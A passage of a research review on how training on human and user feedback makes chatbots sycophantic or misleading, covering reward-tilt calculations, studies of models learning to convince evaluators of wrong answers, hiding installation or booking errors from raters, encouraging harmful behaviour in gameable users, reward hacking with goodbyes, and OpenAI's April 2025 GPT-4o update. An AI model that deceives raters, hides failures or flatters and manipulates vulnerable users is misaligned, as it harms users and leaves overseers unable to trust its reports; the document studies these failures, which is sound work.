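where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting raters' choices on these pairs, and δ is a number such that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, the painkiller example's bias of 0.405 guarantees a positive tilt only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. That is a strict requirement. The paper also constructs a case with four possible answers in which B(x) is 0.316 and the tilt is nevertheless slightly negative, at −0.066.

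B(x) describes a preference for whatever the user believes, not for one side of a debate. It can be positive both for people who think a medicine is poisonous and for people who think it is a miracle cure, so collecting equal numbers of messages from both groups would not remove the preference.

### Picking the best of several answers

A reward model can also shape answers without any retraining. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot produces N answers to a message, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Here N takes the place of β as the measure of optimisation pressure. If U is the share of the model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of a given answer, then

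change in endorsement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-ranking answers, so the change depends on how common endorsement is among those answers.

In the painkiller example, every endorsing answer outranks every correcting one. The user therefore sees a correction only if all N answers are corrections, which has a probability of 0.7^N. The endorsement rate is 51% for N = 2 and 76% for N = 4. If the raters' preference were reversed, these rates would be 9% and 0.8%. Selection depends only on rank, so a reward advantage of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.405. Real rewards vary within each type of answer and overlap between the two types, so the endorsement rate would normally change more slowly as N increases.

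### A penalty that cancels the rise

Developers could counteract the tilt by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. This multiplies the weight of each such answer by e^(−βλ). The endorsement rate then stays where it was if the average weights of the two kinds of answer are equal:

e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, so λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is not larger than m₀, training does not increase endorsement and the penalty is zero. In the example, m₁ = 1.5^β and m₀ = 1, so λ is 0.405 for any β. This penalty removes the advantage raters gave endorsement, so the endorsement rate stays at 30%. When rewards vary within a group, the right penalty can depend on β. For the one appealing kind of endorsement described earlier, it would be about 0.66 at β = 1 and 1.83 at β = 3.

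Of all the trained models that endorse the false belief no more often than the original did, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced. It lowers the total share of endorsing answers without changing the relative probabilities among those answers or among the corrections. So if raters prefer clear explanations to muddled ones, the model can still learn that.

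The penalty prevents training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove it, and three in ten people with Marta's worry would still be told they were right. The penalty also requires a program that can detect both that a user's belief is false and that an answer endorses it. If the program couldn't identify false beliefs and penalised all agreement, it would teach the model to contradict people who were right. Endorsement is also hard to detect, since an answer can support a belief through what it leaves out, and a model under strong optimisation pressure may learn to endorse beliefs in ways the program misses.

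A separate penalty for every message would be impractical, so the paper proposes a single penalty for all false beliefs. This keeps the average endorsement rate from rising, though it can still rise for particular messages. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

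### How often rewards favour endorsement

To find out how common a positive tilt is, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used Sharma and colleagues' test questions, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct the user's mistakes. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences.

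Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), so using a larger reward model did not remove the problem.

Most prompts therefore tilted towards correction, and optimisation should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. This may be why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy fall. But average sycophancy can fall while some users get more sycophantic answers. Suppose 35% of false beliefs have the painkiller example's tilt and the other 65% have its exact reverse. At β = 3, the overall endorsement rate would fall from 30% to 28%, but the rate would be 59% for beliefs where the tilt favours endorsement and 11% for the rest. If raters prefer answers that endorse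 Marta's mistake, training has made the chatbot more likely to endorse it.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and a reward model might give higher scores to an encouraging tone or a particular length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia acknowledge this and did not control for it. Some of the prompts also contained no false belief. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, and the paper lists a prompt type in which the user suggests the correct answer. If such prompts count towards the total, the share for real misconceptions could be different.

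A further experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers separated prompts with a positive tilt from those with a negative tilt, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from another model that had no special instructions. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. The result is less surprising because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, but it does show that a tilt measured on artificial answers carries over to ordinary answers from a different model.

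The evidence about training is weaker. A published RLHF version of that model was more sycophantic across all the prompts than the version before RLHF. This is compatible with most prompts tilting towards correction, since a few strong tilts can outweigh many weak ones. But the researchers compared existing models and did not train one with and without the tilt, so other features of the training might explain the increase.

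### When the person who asks also rates

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons why raters might favour an answer that endorses a user's mistake. A rater may find the answer kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that seems right.

If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own messages. Marta holds the belief in her message, while a stranger probably doesn't. Suppose that people who believe the painkiller is poisonous choose the endorsing answer in 80% of pairs, that everyone else chooses it in 30%, and that one stranger in five holds the belief. Ratings from the people who wrote the messages would then give endorsement a reward advantage of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Strangers would choose it in only 40% of pairs, which gives a reward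 advantage of −0.405. For the same model, messages and answers, and a starting endorsement rate of 30%, training at β = 1 would raise the rate to 63% with the writers' ratings and lower it to 22% with the strangers'.

These numbers are invented, and the prediction is a conjecture that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not test. Sharma and colleagues' raters judged misconceptions they did not hold themselves, and they mostly preferred the truth. This fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because there was no comparison group. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels give it no clear support. People rated sycophantic answers above critical ones by a smaller margin for real conflicts than for imagined ones, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right.

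The conjecture matters for any company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because those come from the people who wrote the messages. Researchers could test it directly by showing the same pairs of answers to those people and to strangers, then comparing how often each group chose the answer that endorsed the message.

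## Can training teach a model to make wrong answers convincing?

A rater can reward a false answer even if she doesn't share the user's mistake or prefer answers that agree with the user. Suppose a paid annotator compares two answers about Marta's painkiller. She wants to choose the accurate one, but she has three minutes and no medical training, so she picks the answer with the clearer argument and more precise figures. If many annotators do this, training rewards answers that look right to someone in a hurry. Accuracy often helps an answer look right, but so do a confident tone and statistics that annotators don't check.

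### Raters who like agreement and raters who miss the error

Both kinds of rater mark a false answer as the better one in the preference data, and both can produce a positive reward tilt. If the annotator later learned that the painkiller is safe, she would want to change her rating, but a rater who chose the agreeing answer because it seemed kinder might not. More time, better tools or more expert raters should therefore reduce missed errors but do much less about raters' preference for agreement. Missed errors can also happen when the user believes nothing false, since a model can argue well for a wrong answer to a neutral question.

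Existing evidence does not always show which problem is occurring. When Sharma and colleagues' raters chose sycophantic answers to the harder misconceptions, they may have missed the errors. But that result reveals little about ordinary training because, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the answers in that human study came from a model explicitly told to deceive. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model would learn to mislead people without being told to.

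### Better approval without better answers

In the first task, reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, programming, the model wrote a solution to a problem, and a large set of automatic tests determined whether it worked. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare how often the model was right with how often people thought it was.

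They trained small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using three rewards. For reading, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set, because a pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

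Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, and a typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
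|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss, and their error rate rose by much more than their approval. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, then out of every 100 answers they accepted about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more right ones. So they had become both more trusting and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

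Less effort by the evaluators does not explain the decline, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. In a control experiment, when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for being correct, accuracy improved and the evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

### What the convincing answers looked like

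The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more persuasive. Its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer about the economics of open-access journals, the trained model made up studies and statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also defended one answer throughout, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

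After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator thought to write, even though those tests were not used in training. In one case, a program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's incorrect programs were generally more tangled, with fewer separate, named parts, so evaluators relied more on testing and less on reading the code.

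Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing on this model, which was trained with ordinary rewards. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that become convincing as a side effect of training.

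### A judge that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues present their set-up as standard RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reran the experiment, intending to build on it, and found that the trained reading model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The training code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models had not seen the story at all. Training under these conditions can't teach a model to answer correctly, though it can still teach it to sound convincing.

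Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model the whole story. They also switched to a newer Llama model that could process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the change of model or instructions also mattered.

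Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real judges often can't check everything. This is only partly convincing, because even a hurried annotator sees some of the evidence, and the reward model was given none. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the limit. That is slightly too strong, since an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them, but few readers would have noticed.

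The criticism leaves some of the original findings intact. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, which still shows that people who had the passage accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. A model also learned to write arguments for a judge without the story, and those arguments persuaded people who could consult it. In the control experiment, rewarding correctness improved the model's accuracy. Unless the control used longer stories, this casts doubt on the claim that the model had no way to learn the right answers.

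The programming result is less affected. Chandna and colleagues found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain the model without these limits. The programming experiment had ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = .049). Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the study shows how strong this incentive is in ordinary training with paid annotators. On the reading task, that doubt is justified.

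### When the rater sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a situation close to that of a judge who sees an argument but not the story. In its theory, the rater knows what she wants and makes no systematic mistakes about what she sees, but she sees only part of what the model did. She has to guess the rest and rates the work by its average value across her guesses. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so given enough ratings, it selects the behaviour that looks best to her, which may not be the best behaviour.

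The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only the log. It first installs a driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second program, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts one more point because the user doesn't know about it.

Suppose the log shows only that the driver was installed. Either the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried the second program and hid the failure, for a total of −5. A rater who considers these equally likely gives the log a score of −2. An openly reported failure has a total of −4, so the hidden failure gets a better score even though it is worse for the user.

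More generally, if p is the rater's suspicion that a short log conceals a failure, and r is the extra cost of concealment, the short log gets a score of 1 − p(5 + r). Hiding failures pays off when this is above −4, which means

p < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding a failure is worthwhile unless the rater is more than 83% sure of a hidden failure. The table gives the average value of each strategy in two cases, calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas.

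| Strategy after installing the driver | Installation works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%: true value | Same case: value to the rater | Installation works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%: true value | Same case: value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best strategy is to attempt the task and report any errors, but hiding errors looks better to the rater, so RLHF selects hiding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant gets a higher score from the rater than it would with the best strategy, and it makes her overestimate its work by more.

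In the second case, the rater is suspicious enough that hiding a failure wouldn't improve the assistant's rating. The next installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But stopping produces a short log, which this rater would take as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, to show the rater that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, which makes the rater underestimate the work less but makes the work worse.

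Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects suboptimal behaviour that scores higher than the optimal behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Making raters more suspicious is therefore not a complete remedy, since it can replace inflated results with wasteful displays of effort. The gap between how well the assistant appears to perform and how well it actually performs would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, but real raters don't have that knowledge.

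Developers could instead design the training to account for the rater seeing only part of what the assistant does. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck. The method can fail because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can't tell from the ratings whether the rater would prefer errors to be suppressed.

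These very simple examples with simulated raters show what training can reward, but not how often this happens. Still, users commonly rate answers without seeing the information behind them. ChatGPT can read web pages that the user never opens, and the user can still give its answer a thumbs-up. If it told Marta that "several studies" linked her painkiller to tiredness, her rating would depend on how believable that sounded. Researchers have since found that a simulated booking assistant trained on users' reactions learned to lie about an error.

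### More argument when the user objects

A user who suspects a mistake can question the chatbot, but in one study the chatbot responded with more persuasion. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues studied 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

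When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first supplied more statistics and other information to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their input and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it combined claims of credibility, more reasoning and friendly language about working together. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies also included large amounts of unrequested data, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgment.

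GPT-4 did the opposite in Sharma and colleagues' rice example, where it caved in. One possible reason is that the rice answer was a single fact that was easy to replace, whereas the consultants' conversations already contained a long case for one brand. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Both behaviours can leave a user with a false belief. If Marta wrongly suspects her painkiller and the chatbot correctly disagrees but then gives in when she objects, she keeps her false belief. If the chatbot was the first to wrongly blame the painkiller and it defends its answer, it gives her more reasons to believe the error, and she comes to accept it. Pressing the chatbot harder is therefore a poor way to find out which of them is right.

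The consultant study covers only one task and one model, GPT-4 from 2023, so it can't show how current chatbots respond to objections. The commentator Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and if it didn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable choice. Many of the consultants' prompts also asked for clarification or justification, and adding supporting arguments is a natural response to that. The number of participants is unclear, since *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants for what appears to be the same research. The 72 may be a subset.

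The study also does not show that training caused the behaviour. Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes it to systems like GPT-4 being designed for "adoption and stickiness", but the consultants used only the finished product. To test her explanation, researchers would need to raise the same objections to clearly right and clearly wrong recommendations, before and after the model is trained on human ratings.

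## What happens when users' own reactions become the training signal?

If a company trains its chatbot on Marta's thumbs-up, the person who holds the mistaken belief also judges the answer. A paid annotator follows written guidelines and has no stake in whether the painkiller is harming Marta. Companies still have good reasons to want reactions like hers.

### Why companies want users' reactions

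User feedback is free and keeps arriving as long as people use the product. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that it suits companies commercially, because satisfied users tend to use a product more, and that it could help a chatbot adapt to individual tastes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a Meta report (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), argues that annotators' priorities may not match users' priorities.

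The two kinds of data also have different forms. An annotator usually compares two answers to the same message, whereas a user normally sees one answer and either reacts or doesn't. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a set of annotators' comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels predicted annotators' choices with only 3% less accuracy than one trained on the full comparisons, so the form alone makes little difference. But the annotators had still seen both answers when they judged them, and a user's click also depends on the user's mood, the topic and the stage of the conversation.

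Training on users' reactions also gives the model information about the person rating its answers. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. But a user's messages, and any notes the product has stored about her, can reveal what kind of answer she will reward.

### What a click records

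Most answers get no reaction. Users of Meta's chatbot could mark a message with a heart, and they did so for about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, a company needs about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat on a friendly note. Hearts are therefore a poor measure of how well the chatbot answers medical questions.

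Developers can also look for feedback in what a user writes next. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. About 82% of the follow-up messages expressed no feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Their share is probably so much higher because they count rephrasing a request or asking for more detail as negative feedback. Both studies found that praise was rare.

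Sorting such messages automatically is also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label every follow-up message in a conversation as positive, negative or neither, its labels matched the human labels only 55% of the time.

Training on user feedback can make a model behave worse, even when the feedback is correctly identified. In conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, Liu and colleagues found that much of the praise came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. *WildReward* describes the opposite case, in which a model rightly refuses a request and the user complains. Training on either reaction would make the model less safe.

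Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to give more answers like the ones users had praised and fewer like the ones they had criticised. Using feedback from WildChat, one model's score on a benchmark of difficult real requests rose from −19.0 to 11.7, while the other's fell from 26.0 to 24.3. Training both models on new answers from a stronger model worked much better.

### Do users reward agreement more than annotators do?

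Errors in user feedback could be harmless if they cancelled out, but they won't if users consistently favour answers that agree with them when they are wrong. Whether people do this more when judging their own conversations than when judging strangers' is still untested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), another study from Meta, offers indirect evidence. It compares votes by Chatbot Arena's users with recruited people's judgments in two datasets. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, crowd-workers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment used annotators from five countries.

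A language model rated how much each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Conversations compared | Chatbot Arena users | HH-RLHF crowd-workers | Community Alignment annotators |
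|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

Overall, Chatbot Arena's users did not favour agreement more than the crowd-workers did. But they favoured it much more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, or when a lot depended on the answer, which is when agreement can do the most harm.

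This fits the idea that people are worse judges of answers to their own messages, but the comparison can't establish it because the three sets contain different questions and answers, and their judges had different instructions. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena come to test models and may not care about the question they ask. The largest gap also concerns moral claims, not factual ones like Marta's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used a simpler measure, whether an answer agreed when it shouldn't have. On that measure, the answers that Chatbot Arena's users preferred were only slightly worse than the ones they rejected.

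### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot on users' reactions and then deploys it to real users. They first trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a message a heart, using a million messages, 100,000 of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments, but the reward for predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to versions, each version answered at least a million messages.

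| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The training worked in the sense that users gave 28% more hearts, but the absolute change was small, from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million messages.

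Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the smaller weight and 16% for the larger. These percentages mean little, because only differences between rewards matter. If the Bradley-Terry model fits these scores, a fall of 0.25 in reward means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer in roughly 56% of comparisons.

Because people often give a heart as they leave, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, sometimes to people who had only just greeted it. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This is reward hacking, where training raises the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

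Both heart-trained versions also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model did not reliably separate factual answers from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward accuracy. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

None of the reported results measures how often the chatbot endorsed false beliefs, so the experiment does not show that hearts made it sycophantic. There is reason to suspect they did, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth alone made models less accurate. But Meta's chatbot was also rewarded for helpfulness, which may have limited such errors.

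### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues studied the more dangerous possibilities with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that had already been through safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

1. The model converses with simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users score its replies according to how satisfied they are.
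3. The researchers keep the conversations with the highest and lowest scores, as if those users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

For the last step, they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from separate good and bad examples without needing two answers to the same message. They continued until the scores stopped rising.

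The conversations covered four kinds of use. In each, the simulated users rewarded something that a careful developer would not want.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk with a user who has a strong urge, for instance to take drugs or steal | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to act on it |
| Help with a booking, where the booking tool fails but the user can't see this | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, to put the user off the trip, or to continue as if it had not tried to book |
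| Advice for a user who is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A conversation in which they went ahead, because the simulated experience was pleasant | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards trying it |
| Questions about politics that reveal the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme as training continued. The starting model had shown almost none of it, apart from some bad advice and a lot of political agreement. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive or encourage anyone. Its replies varied slightly by chance, and training reinforced the ones that scored well.

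The therapy and politics settings are cases of sycophancy. The booking assistant's lies are closer to Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides its errors from a rater who sees only part of its work. The advice setting combines the conversation loop with the training loop. A reply influences what the user does, and the user feels good about doing it, which raises the score used in training. Training therefore rewards the model for changing the user's behavior as well as for pleasing her.

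The researchers also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered, although it had not done this during training. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes described misleading the user as for the user's own good. Such written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is weak evidence that the model was following a strategy. But the result suggests that a developer can't rely on the model's explanations to reveal the problem.

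### When only a few users are vulnerable

Users in distress are unlikely to all reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into "gameable" ones, who give good feedback for harmful encouragement, and others who prefer sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user. The profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. One invented user was a 49-year-old IT manager with high blood pressure who tended to follow suggestions without questioning them and wondered whether it was too late to quit smoking.

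Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented scores shows why a small group is not safe just because it is outnumbered. Suppose most users score sound advice at 0.8 and harmful encouragement at 0.1, while gameable users score them at 0.3 and 0.9. If 2% of users are gameable, the average scores are as follows:

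- Sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790
- Harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
- Sound advice for most users and encouragement for gameable ones: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

Because of the majority's preferences, the model loses reward if it encourages everyone, but those preferences don't protect the minority once the model can tell the groups apart. The average gain from treating the groups differently is small because few users are gameable, but the gain for each gameable user is 0.6, which is a strong incentive.

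The profiles made it easy for the model to tell gameable users from others. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the profiles didn't describe gameable users as gullible. The model still needed some consistent difference between the groups. Real users who reward harmful answers may not resemble one another as closely, though stored memories of past chats would give a model more information for identifying them.

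### Tests and safeguards that fell short

Testing before release might not catch such a model. Williams and colleagues gave their models two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. Even training with only gameable simulated users often left the scores about the same. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

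There are two likely reasons. The test questions contained no profile of a vulnerable person, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. They also measured whether a model answers trivia correctly under pressure, and a model can do that and still tell a lonely smoker that there is no point in quitting.

Mixing ordinary safety training data into every cycle did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

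The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini as a judge that could remove conversations from the training data. In different versions, the judge had a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles or a five-point scale. Another version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best across the four settings.

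In the booking setting, the judge could stop the model from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. But the model then learned to discourage users from booking, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This discouragement would be harder for a user or a developer to notice than a missing ticket.

In the booking and advice conversations, the judge often missed the harmful replies. In the therapy and politics conversations, it detected and removed most of them, but the remaining borderline examples were enough to train the model to behave badly. A filter can therefore work well on individual conversations and still leave examples that consistently favour harmful behaviour.

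### How far the simulation applies to real products

Llama-3-8B is much smaller and older than the models in current chatbots. The same harmful behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so they are not limited to one model. But Gemma 2 is also from 2024, and the result doesn't show how newer models with different safety training would respond.

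The bigger limitation is that the feedback was simulated. Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that harmful replies could earn high scores, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They had no real users, partly because exposing people to these models could be unethical. They argue that training can go wrong even if only a small minority of users rewards harmful replies. The 2% result reasonably supports this, but the simulation cannot show that such a minority exists or how consistently its members would reward harm.

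The simulated users also gave far more feedback than real users do, because every conversation received a score. If 2% of real users were gameable and reacted as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, a million messages would yield about 20 reactions from gameable users. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still collect many thousands of these reactions, but they would be mixed with reactions given for other reasons. Williams and colleagues' basic experiments also used satisfaction as the only reward, while companies normally combine several.

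No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies a related problem, models competing for audiences, rather than a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings from its own users. For now, the simulation is good evidence that user feedback can produce targeted harm under conditions that favour it, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

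The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see there was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

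OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

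Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an answer that endorses a false belief 0.4 lower than one that corrects it, while the reward from thumbs scores it 1.2 higher. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the reward tilt is

−0.4(1 − w) + 1.2w = −0.4 + 1.6w

Training favours correction as long as w is below 25%. At 15%, the tilt is −0.16. Suppose another change, on its own, moves the original tilt from −0.4 to −0.2. Each change looks acceptable because the tilt stays negative. But if their effects add, the combined tilt is +0.04 and training favours endorsement. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so nobody outside the company can check whether the update worked like this.

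### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their tests did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had researchers working on related problems, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

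The numbers were favourable, but some testers were uneasy about the update. The company released it because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it also relied on users' reactions. According to OpenAI, such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users favour agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will do well on all of these. The test could show that people liked the update, but it could hardly show whether they liked it because it agreed with them.

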